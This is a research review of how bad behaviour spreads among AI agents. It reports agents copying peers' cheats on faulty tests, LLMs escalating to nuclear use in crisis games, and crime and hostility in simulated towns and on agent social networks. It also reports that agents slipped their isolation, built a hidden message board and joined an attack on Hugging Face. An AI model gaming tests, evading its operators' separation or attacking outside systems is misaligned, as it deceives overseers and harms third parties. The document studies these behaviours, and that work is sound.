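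A study of a different task also suggests that agents respond more to a peer's punishment than to a peer's escape from it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers under an environmental rule that excluded the cheapest ones. When enforcement was weak, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. If permission alone drove copying, this news should have lowered compliance in more models, although escaping an audit is a weaker signal than official acceptance.

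Approval and a working example therefore both seem to contribute to copying, though Vaid's experiments give clearer evidence that approval increases copying than of how it does so. An experiment could separate the two by telling some agents that the system had accepted a teammate's forbidden shortcut, without showing them the code. Others would see the code with a note saying that it passes the tests but is not allowed, without mentioning a penalty.

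Vaid's experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments show what happens once a cheat is in the record, but not how often a working team would produce one or whether other kinds of violation spread as easily.

### Reviewers and warnings

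One safeguard is a reviewer that reads the code instead of relying on the tests. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

That figure does not show how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected code, because anywhere from 0% to 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated with an empty record in Vaid's other experiments, depending partly on the instructions. Most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected, which is better evidence that rejection offers limited protection. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help more, but Vaid did not test this.

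Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, agents saw a record showing that one of six teammates had cheated, with no label on the cheat. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

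The warning's effect also depended on where it appeared. A note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated with it, compared with 81 without it). A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own solution also had no effect.

Honest agents may not warn their teammates when a colleague cheats. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, only 60 of 1,260 agents posted anything in the team chat, though the instructions discouraged posting. The Claude models instead reported the cheating colleague to the user in about 90% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 20% or fewer. Such reports may help the user but come too late to warn teammates.

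### Why the ranking of models changes

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a very different order among models. They trained small open models with rewards for passing flawed tests until the models cheated regularly, then showed code from these models to other agents as examples. After seeing ten examples of the more contagious of two cheats, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. This cheat looked like an ordinary part of a software project, while the less contagious one seemed out of place.

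Differences in model versions and test situations may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Vaid's OpenAI models copied readily and Claude did not, but the studies tested different versions, and Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7. Vaid's agents could also run the tests and see that honest code failed. When Hu and colleagues told agents that their first attempt had failed and let them try again, GPT-5.5 cheated in 15% of those cases with three examples and in 25% with ten. A model that ignores a teammate's cheat at first may still use it when its own solution doesn't work.

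This explains less about Claude. Claude Opus 5 cheated after failures in roughly a third to a half of cases, whereas Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's and Ozer's experiments. The newer version may be more honest, or those experiments may have made honesty easier. Vaid's instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Opus 5.5 was probably able to cheat, since it recognized the faulty test and reported it. Running both versions on both sets of tasks would show which explanation is right.

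Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents hand code on to one another. Each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let x be the small share of these that are cheats, θ the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes without having seen any. The chance of seeing a cheat is about kx, so the agent produces a new cheat with probability kxθ. Since most other passing submissions are honest, the new share of cheats is about:

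new x = (kθ / u) × x

If agents see five submissions, θ is 0.1 and they can solve 40% of the tasks honestly, the share grows by a quarter at each step, since 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25. If they can solve 80%, the factor falls to 0.625 and the share shrinks. Cheating therefore spreads more easily when tasks are harder, even if the agents' willingness to cheat stays the same.

Across the full range of tasks in the experiments, honest solutions mostly diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, however, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and it increased in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

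Here too, reviewers that read the code reduced cheating, but they rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests. A passing test result can therefore mislead the reviewer as well as the next programmer.

### Traits that travel in ordinary text

A tendency that one model acquires in training can influence other models through ordinary working text. Hu and colleagues trained models to cheat when writing code, then had them write plans for other agents, a task they had not been trained on. Agents that followed plans from the more influential cheating model cheated on up to 41% of problems, compared with at most 1% when the planner had not been trained to cheat. The planner passed on a strategy that the programmer could read and carry out.

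Agents can pass on justifications for cheating as well as the cheating itself. Among the agents that cheated in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 13.7% called cheating normal or common practice when the colleague had confessed, compared with 3.4% when the colleague was silent. They seldom repeated the colleague's claim that everyone cheats, and more often described cheating as "the team norm". In Hu and colleagues' chains of Gemini agents, the comments that justified one of the cheats became more frequent and more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.

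Agents can also lose traits through contact with other agents. Hussain and Nielbo cite work by Baltaji and colleagues (2024) in which agents abandoned their assigned personas under peer pressure.

How long an agent keeps a tendency it has picked up depends on what remains in its context. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its record had been empty.

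Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the influence, unless the cheat remains in files the next agent reads. Hu and colleagues found that cheating also spread through a shared memory of earlier submissions. If developers later train a model on such records, the tendency to cheat could become part of its weights, and clearing the context would no longer remove it. Vaid regards this as an open problem.

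None of these experiments tested whether a bias on one subject can pass through text about another. An agent can learn how to cheat directly from another agent's cheating code or confession. A political leaning in a report on delivery schedules would be much harder for a reviewer or another agent to notice. To test for such a transfer, researchers could give one agent a known bias on a topic, remove every message that mentions the topic, and compare the views of agents that read the remaining messages with those of agents that read a neutral agent's messages.

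## Does hostility between agents escalate?

Hostility escalates only if each hostile act provokes a stronger one, whereas cheating can spread by copying alone. Experimenters can easily make agents hostile, but it is much harder to show that one agent's hostility caused another's. For example, two agents competing for a shrinking fuel supply may threaten each other more every hour because they are responding to each other's threats, or simply because the fuel is running out.

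Calming one agent should also calm the other if they are provoking each other, but it won't help much if the shortage is causing the hostility.

### Wargames with older models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which eight agents each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. All eight ran on the same model, which was one of five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, that are now long out of date. Every day, each agent chose from 27 actions, including messages, trade agreements and a nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences.

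Most of the models escalated, even in games that began without a conflict. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The arms races resemble the mutual reaction in Richardson's equations, but the escalation also came in sudden jumps, which those equations don't produce.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran the peaceful starting scenario on a small model, Mistral 7B, and scored every action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37. It fell to 2.76 when the prompt told each agent to think privately about de-escalation before acting, and to 3.33 when they instead lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Some of the escalation may therefore have started with unlikely choices, like those of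 the chance instigators in Macy and Evtushenko's crowds.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is limited to ten runs per condition with one small model. Hostility also grew in their games even with the de-escalation prompt, which slowed the rise but still left the score at 6.5 on the last day.

### Nuclear crisis games

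The most detailed crisis simulation on newer models is by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country has more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each turn has three steps:

1. Each agent assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
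2. It predicts what the opponent will do next.
3. It announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match.

Both sides act at the same time and see each other's announcement and action only afterwards. They choose from 30 options, which Payne scores from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres), with 0 for a return to the starting positions and 100 for all-out conventional war. The agents see descriptions of the options but not the scores. The side that takes the more aggressive action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that makes them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knows the escalation was unintended.

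Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The table shows how often each model reached four levels, as a share of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two):

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat against cities (850) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
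| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This count may overstate actual use because it includes threats against cities, which rank higher but don't involve firing a weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions at 725 and 950 on the escalation scale.

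In these games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models de-escalated only by attacking less. The most conciliatory action they took, returning to the starting positions, made up 6.9% of all choices.

At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, its actions went beyond what it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases.

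### Did threats lead to retreat or reply?

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of nuclear-level actions and after 18% of actions at the level of tactical use or above (another count in the paper gives 4 of 28, or 14%). Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). The opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208.

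Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. These figures don't quite show that, because an opponent that holds steady hasn't escalated. They also need a comparison with turns without a threat. If opponents step down on 27% of those turns too, the threats made no difference.

Games that share a scenario but have different players are more informative. In one scenario, allied countries were watching whether each leader would back down. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. So the scenario alone doesn't determine how far a crisis escalates, and two restrained players can keep each other restrained, as Richardson's equations would predict.

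When GPT-5.2 played Claude in that scenario, the game reached 575, a nuclear attack on a military base. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have escalated beyond that level alone. This was one-sided aggression rather than a spiral.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of its games with a deadline. Near the end of one game, it wrote that it was behind, that no turns were left to recover, and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". The prospect of losing seems to have triggered this escalation more than anything the opponent had just done.

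However, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, some of them about national survival.

### How much of this comes from the scenario?

Some of the prompts strongly encourage nuclear war. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders read that hesitation means annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The rules also penalise restraint by giving territory to the more aggressive side, so GPT-5.2's losses in open-ended games are weak evidence that restraint would fail in a real crisis. The prompts do not fully determine what the agents do, however. In the first-strike scenario, Claude doubted the intelligence reports and began by returning to the starting positions.

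Another objection is that the stakes are fictional. An agent may launch missiles in a game because nobody dies, as people do in video games. To prevent this, Rivera and colleagues told their agents that the actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the agents still escalated. Newer models may be better at recognizing a game whatever they are told. Payne defends the work by saying that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that the purpose is to learn how they reason about a crisis.

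The agents may also be imitating the Cold War literature in their training data. Payne replies that some historical grounding is desirable, because it lets models use their knowledge. He adds that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that models given the same prompts behaved very differently. This shows that the prompt alone doesn't determine the outcome, but it doesn't rule out imitation, since different models could have learned different patterns from the same books. The leader profiles also affected what the models wrote. The prompt described one leader as unpredictable, and both Claude and Gemini, when playing him, wrote about using their reputation for unpredictability.

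A further limit is that Payne ran all his games in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they have to reason in Japanese.

Models can be aggressive in response to a situation alone, without an opponent to provoke them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions in 76 crises written by experts, with real countries in the leading role. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended use more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned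 a nuclear strike as a possible response.

These low rates are compatible with quite frequent nuclear use in long games. Suppose two agents each make 15 decisions, about the average in Payne's games, and each decision has a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, whatever the other side does. The probability of at least one strike is then:

1 − (1 − 0.019)³⁰ = 0.44

So 44% of such games would involve nuclear use even without any escalation. Payne's figure of 95% is well above that, but the number of games that went nuclear depends on both how the agents reacted to each other and how many chances they had to use nuclear weapons.

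Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. With so much variation, a single game for each pairing and scenario is weak evidence. A better test would have a model play against a scripted opponent whose hostility the researcher sets at random each turn, much as Payne's accidents sometimes do by chance. If the model responds to an increase in hostility with a larger increase in its next action, the hostility is self-reinforcing.

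### Attacking before anyone has done anything

The simplest conflict game offers only two choices, to attack or do nothing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play it 320 times. The best result for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack. Doing nothing while the other attacks is the worst. The players choose at the same time, and the game ends after the first round in which anyone attacks, or after ten peaceful rounds. Each version has 80 games:

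| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two players who don't know the game's length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% | 33 of 34 |

No agent has anything to retaliate for in the first round, so nearly all of these wars began because an agent feared an attack or hoped to profit from attacking. In Richardson's terms, they came from grievances rather than reactions. The game also cannot show escalation, because it ends before the victim can retaliate.

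A third player makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive. If each agent independently attacks with probability 0.4, war breaks out in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of games with two players and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% with three. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic two-player version but did so in 30% of its three-player games.

Announcing the length of the game led every model, including Claude, to go to war. The agents often explained that there is no future cooperation to protect in round ten, the last round, so both sides should attack. Since both sides will attack in round ten anyway, there is nothing to protect in round nine either, and the same argument applies back to round one. As with GPT-5.2 in the nuclear games, models that were otherwise restrained became aggressive when they knew when the game would end.

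First-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could message each other, even though they saw each other's messages only from the second round on. Apparently, knowing that they would be able to talk was enough to reduce attacks. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, which may explain why peace lasted after a peaceful first round, but not why fewer agents attacked at the start.

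### Does a hostile game change an agent's attitudes?

An agent that goes through several rounds of betrayal might become more willing to betray others. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 3,500 games with three players and five rounds. In each round, the players chatted, and then each decided separately for each opponent whether to cooperate. One type of game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperating players get 3 points each and two defecting players get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The other types were chicken, in which the worst outcome is when neither player backs down, and the stag hunt, in which players score highest if both trust each other.

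Before and after each game, the researchers asked the agent yes-or-no questions about twelve traits. Six traits were prosocial, such as agreeableness, and four were antisocial: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the end justifies the means, and a willingness to manipulate people. The other two concerned attitudes to risk. The agent's score for each trait is the share of its answers that fit the trait.

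In some games, all three players had the same brief instructions describing them as competitive game players. In others, one of these ordinary players played with a benevolent player, told to value the well-being of others, and a malicious one, allowed to lie and use any other means to win. The table gives the average change in the ordinary player's four antisocial scores, in percentage points. The last two columns are for remedies that Chang and colleagues tried in the mixed games.

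| Model | Three ordinary players | With a malicious and a benevolent player | Instructions repeated | Instructions and own traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial even among ordinary players, and more so when another player was malicious. Qwen became less antisocial in both cases. The scores of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, hardly changed, although the model became slightly more prosocial on four of the six prosocial traits.

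The malicious player apparently had a large effect on Llama, whose average change more than tripled. But the game must also have had an effect, because attitudes shifted even when no player had malicious instructions. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt included a threat to shut down the player with the lowest score.

These results are better evidence of contagion than of escalation. An agent that comes to agree that the end justifies the means has changed its answers to a questionnaire, but it hasn't necessarily treated anyone worse. A better test of escalation would compare how often betrayed agents betray someone in the next round with how often agents whose partners cooperated do so.

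Reminding agents of their instructions often made their behavior worse. For Llama, the drop in agreeableness grew from 32 to 46 points when the software repeated the instructions every turn. Chang and colleagues explain that much of a model's good behavior comes from traits that its instructions don't mention. The repeated instructions also described the agent as a competitive game player and didn't mention kindness, so repeating them may simply have encouraged it to compete.

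The researchers' own remedy is to remind the model of its existing traits. Before the game, they identify traits on which the model scores above 85%. During the game, they add a matching statement to the repeated instructions, for example that it is important to treat others with kindness and respect. By their criteria, this worked better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. With three of the four models, agents given these statements also won more often than agents given only the instructions.

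However, the statements come from the same set of questions the researchers use to measure the traits, so an agent that has just read that kindness is important will probably say so when asked. The remedy is worth trying because it is easy to apply and doesn't require access to a model's weights, but its effect on how agents treat each other matters more than its effect on their trait scores.

### Hostility in a simulated town

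Games with a few fixed moves give agents little room to avoid each other or reconcile. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, instead let 25 agents live in a virtual town for three simulated days. The agents planned their own time, went to work, visited the café and talked to whomever they met. The researchers divided them into two arbitrary groups. They repeatedly told some agents that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither.

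Hostile acts peaked sharply early and then declined unevenly, but statements about threats continued. Threats to safety and resources led to more hostility than threats to values. Adding a threat to values made no difference when agents already faced threats to safety and resources.

To see what drove these changes, Abdurahman and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the number of hostile acts per hour, in which a one-unit increase in a factor multiplies the expected number by e^β. Each additional unit of hostility in the previous hour raised the expected number by only about 4% (β = 0.04). Each additional unit of non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour reduced it by about 37% (β = −0.46).

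In this town, then, little hostility carried over from one hour to the next. The estimate doesn't separate retaliation from unprovoked hostility, so individual agents may still have retaliated.

The calming effect of contact is less certain than the effect of the threats, because the researchers assigned the threats but let the agents choose how much contact to have. Agents that were already calmer may have been more willing to talk to the other group. However, the threat conditions did not predict how much contact occurred. Assigning some agents to work alongside the other group would show whether contact itself calms them.

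The threats were close to instructions. A typical statement said that the agent strongly felt physically threatened by the other group. To check that such statements did more than prompt the agents to play a part, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that went with hostile responses. Strengthening the hostility pattern raised the rated hostility of the model's responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. All the threat statements activated this pattern. Those about values activated it at least as strongly as those about safety and resources, but produced less hostile behavior in the town. A model's internal response to a threat is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave over three days among other agents.

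### Crime in Emergence World

The company Emergence AI ran a similar experiment for much longer and gave the agents far more freedom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, including tools for voting, hugging, punching and intimidating. Agents keep diaries and records of their relationships, and can pass new rules with a 70% majority. They must keep earning energy to survive. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software doesn't prevent them.

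The researchers ran five worlds of ten agents each for up to about 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed them. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the study, gives these figures from one representative run:

| World | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
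| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days because they neglected to secure energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world collapsed after about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still increasing at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | Crimes levelled off when seven agents died |

Gemini's and Grok's worlds both had about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total was far higher because its world lasted longer. A rising total doesn't show escalation, because it also rises when crimes are committed at a constant rate. Emergence AI reports repeated escalation late in Gemini's world, but determining whether each crime made the next one more likely or more serious would require a record of who did what to whom, in order.

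The company suggests that mixing models may partly contain runaway escalation, since the mixed world had fewer crimes than Gemini's. The deaths could also explain the difference, because three survivors have fewer opportunities for crime, and fewer potential victims, than ten agents.

The Claude agents committed no crimes in a world of their own, but in the mixed world they turned to intimidation and theft. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population it lives in. The company goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its peers. It ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern, but says it is not making causal claims about the models.

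Learning from peers is only one possible explanation for the thefts. The Claude agents may have been retaliating against agents that had robbed them, which would be closer to escalation, or they may have stolen because others had left them short of energy. Agents that had learned a norm would also rob peaceful neighbours, retaliating agents would mainly target those who had harmed them, and agents in need would stop once they had enough energy. The platform logs every action, so researchers could check the logs for these patterns. They could also place Claude agents in a world with equally scarce energy where the other agents never commit crimes.

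## What has happened where agents met outside experiments?

Emergence AI could rerun its town with peaceful neighbours to see whether the Claude agents still stole, but nobody can rerun a public platform or a security incident under changed conditions. Agents that act alike in these settings may have influenced one another, but they may also be copies of one model facing the same situation, or they may have sought each other out because they were already similar.

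For example, suppose half of a population has impossible tasks and half has ordinary ones. Agents cheat on 60% of impossible tasks and 5% of ordinary ones, and nobody influences anybody. Each agent is linked to one other agent with the same kind of task. If an agent's contact has cheated, the agent probably has an impossible task itself:

probability of an impossible task = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.92

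probability of cheating = 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.56

If the contact has not cheated, the same calculation gives 0.21. Agents with a cheating contact are therefore more than twice as likely to cheat, although no agent has learned anything from another.

Four kinds of data help to separate influence from likeness:

- *Timing.* If two agents were just as alike before they had any contact, the contact did not make them so.
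- *Exposure.* A record of what every agent read, including those that read a message and did nothing, shows how often readers go on to act.
- *A comparison group.* Agents with the same model and task but no contact show what the others would have done anyway.
- *Arbitrary details.* Many agents may think of cheating separately, but if they all choose the same odd name for a file, they probably copied it.

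### Similar agents on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social platform whose users are all language model agents. A person writes a backstory describing an agent's personality, and the agent then runs by itself. The software repeatedly prompts it to choose an action, such as posting, replying, looking up trending posts or following another agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. The models are old, and two of them, Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced over 80% of the platform's content.

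Hashemi and Macy converted each agent's posts into a list of numbers representing their content, then measured how closely the lists matched. When agents formed links, they were already 1.91 times as similar to the agents they followed as to the others. People also tend to link with those who are similar to them. The figure may be somewhat too high, because each list averages an agent's posts, and if that average includes posts from after the link formed, some later influence would be counted as initial similarity.

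The similarity between linked agents also rose about sixfold in a year. It rose among 4,805 agents without a backstory too, so matching backstories cannot fully explain the increase. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with influence, but call their work descriptive, not causal. Agents can unfollow each other, so the links that survive for a year may be those between similar agents. All agents on the platform may also have shifted in the same direction, because they saw the same trending posts or the platform's operators changed the models. Tracking pairs of unlinked agents over the same months would show how much of the increase came from this general shift.

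Knowing an agent's neighbours made its politics slightly easier to predict. A small model given only an agent's backstory correctly predicted whether the agent leaned liberal or conservative 63% of the time. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised this to 68%. Agents choosing contacts similar to themselves would also produce this improvement, so it doesn't show that neighbours influenced each other.

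To measure how strongly agents sorted themselves, Hashemi and Macy used a coefficient that is 0 if links ignore a trait and 1 if agents link only to others who share it. They compared the results with earlier studies of people:

| Trait | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Has posted something toxic | 0.064 | 0.125 to 0.150 |
| Has posted at least four toxic posts, compared with none | 0.100 | 0.200 to 0.228 |
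| Liberal or conservative | 0.13 | 0.58 |

By this measure, agents were less segregated than people. On another measure, which records how one-sided each agent's contacts are, Chirper.ai scored 0.78 and human networks 0.33 to 0.42. Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents were more polarized than people. Of the agents with a clear political leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. Even an agent that followed others at random would have mostly liberal contacts, so the high score may largely reflect the small number of conservatives.

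About 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once, according to a Google tool that rates text. Most of the toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents, not from a few extreme ones. For 80% of the agents that posted something toxic, their toxic posts drew slightly less engagement than their other posts. For the remaining 20%, toxic posts drew far more.

The hashtag #AIRights started with an agent that had 71 followers, when the average was about 38, and eventually 1,833 agents used it. #KillAllHumans started with an agent that had 9 followers, and only 91 agents used it. In Watts's model, too, a well-connected starter is more likely to set off a large cascade. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of the starter from that of the message, and AI rights may appeal to more agents.

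### Do toxic posts provoke toxic replies?

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) examined replies on Chirper.ai in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*. They could not see what an agent had read, so they counted it as exposed only to posts it had answered. Replies to toxic posts were more likely to be toxic. The more posts an agent had answered, the more likely it was to have written at least one toxic reply, and they interpret this as an effect of repeated exposure.

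That probability would rise even if exposure had no lasting effect. If every reply has a 3% chance of being toxic, whatever came before, the chance of at least one toxic reply in fifty is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. Their prediction test has the same problem. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted with 87% accuracy whether it ever wrote a toxic reply, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes". But an agent that comments a lot will both answer more toxic posts and write more toxic replies.

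The difference in toxicity between replies to toxic posts and replies to harmless ones is better evidence of influence, but agents chose which posts to answer, and an abusive agent may look for quarrels. Coppolillo and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions of agents that had written toxic replies. About 68% contained no instruction to be toxic. The rest did, so some of the platform's hostility came fairly directly from the people who set up the agents.

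Hashemi and Macy also tried a remedy. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share the same post again, and reminded half of them to consider first what harm the post could do. The reminder made agents 43% less willing to share. This comparison measured what agents said they would do, not what they later posted.

### Tone on Moltbook

Moltbook is a newer and larger social network for agents. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) studied almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from late January to early May 2026. A language model labelled each text negative, neutral or positive. On 300 texts that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 84% of the time.

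Negative posts drew 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. To find out whether the comments were negative too, Ben Chaabane and colleagues paired every reply with the text it answered. They then shuffled the replies at random, which shows what the pairs would look like if agents ignored the tone of what they were answering:

| Text answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
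|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

On Moltbook, negative texts receive about ten percentage points more negative replies than chance would produce, and ten points fewer positive ones, so agents match the tone of what they answer to some extent. Some of this could come from the topic, since two agents discussing a software failure will both use negative words. Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that replies mostly neutralize negativity, because neutral replies to negative texts are much more common than negative ones. But neutral replies are just as common after shuffling, so their number reflects how agents on Moltbook usually write.

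The effect is too weak to sustain itself through replies. With about 1.54 comments per post and 29.7% of replies to negative texts being negative, a negative post leads to about 0.46 negative comments. Comments receive only about one reply for every eight, so most negative exchanges end quickly. The most active 10% of agents account for part of the matching. Without them, the share of negative replies to negative texts falls from 29.7% to 23.5%.

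Ben Chaabane and colleagues found little sign that tone spreads from one day to the next. The average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with the tone of comments on the same day and 0.54 with that of comments on the following day. These figures are weak evidence for or against spread, because two slowly changing averages will give similar correlations whether or not one affects the other. The researchers also suggest that the network recovers from its most negative days, but three days later the average tone had returned less than a tenth of the way to normal.

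The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. It relies on earlier research, such as the Facebook experiment on emotional contagion, rather than on human conversations analysed in the same way. That experiment measured a tiny change in people's choice of words, which can't be compared with the share of negative replies. It remains unclear whether tone is more or less contagious on Moltbook than among people.

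It is also unclear how much of the activity the agents' owners directed. Ben Chaabane and colleagues treat the agents as autonomous and do not test whether owners told them what to write. If an owner had an agent start a quarrel, only the replies show how agents react, and if owners steered the replies too, the table partly describes people's behavior. Researchers would need the owners' instructions as well as the posts to find out.

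### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three obtained more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, so they could often trace what an agent had read before it acted, which is impossible on Chirper.ai.

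The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part. When the replies arrived, the agent that started the board underestimated its own influence and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

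The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first one's work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

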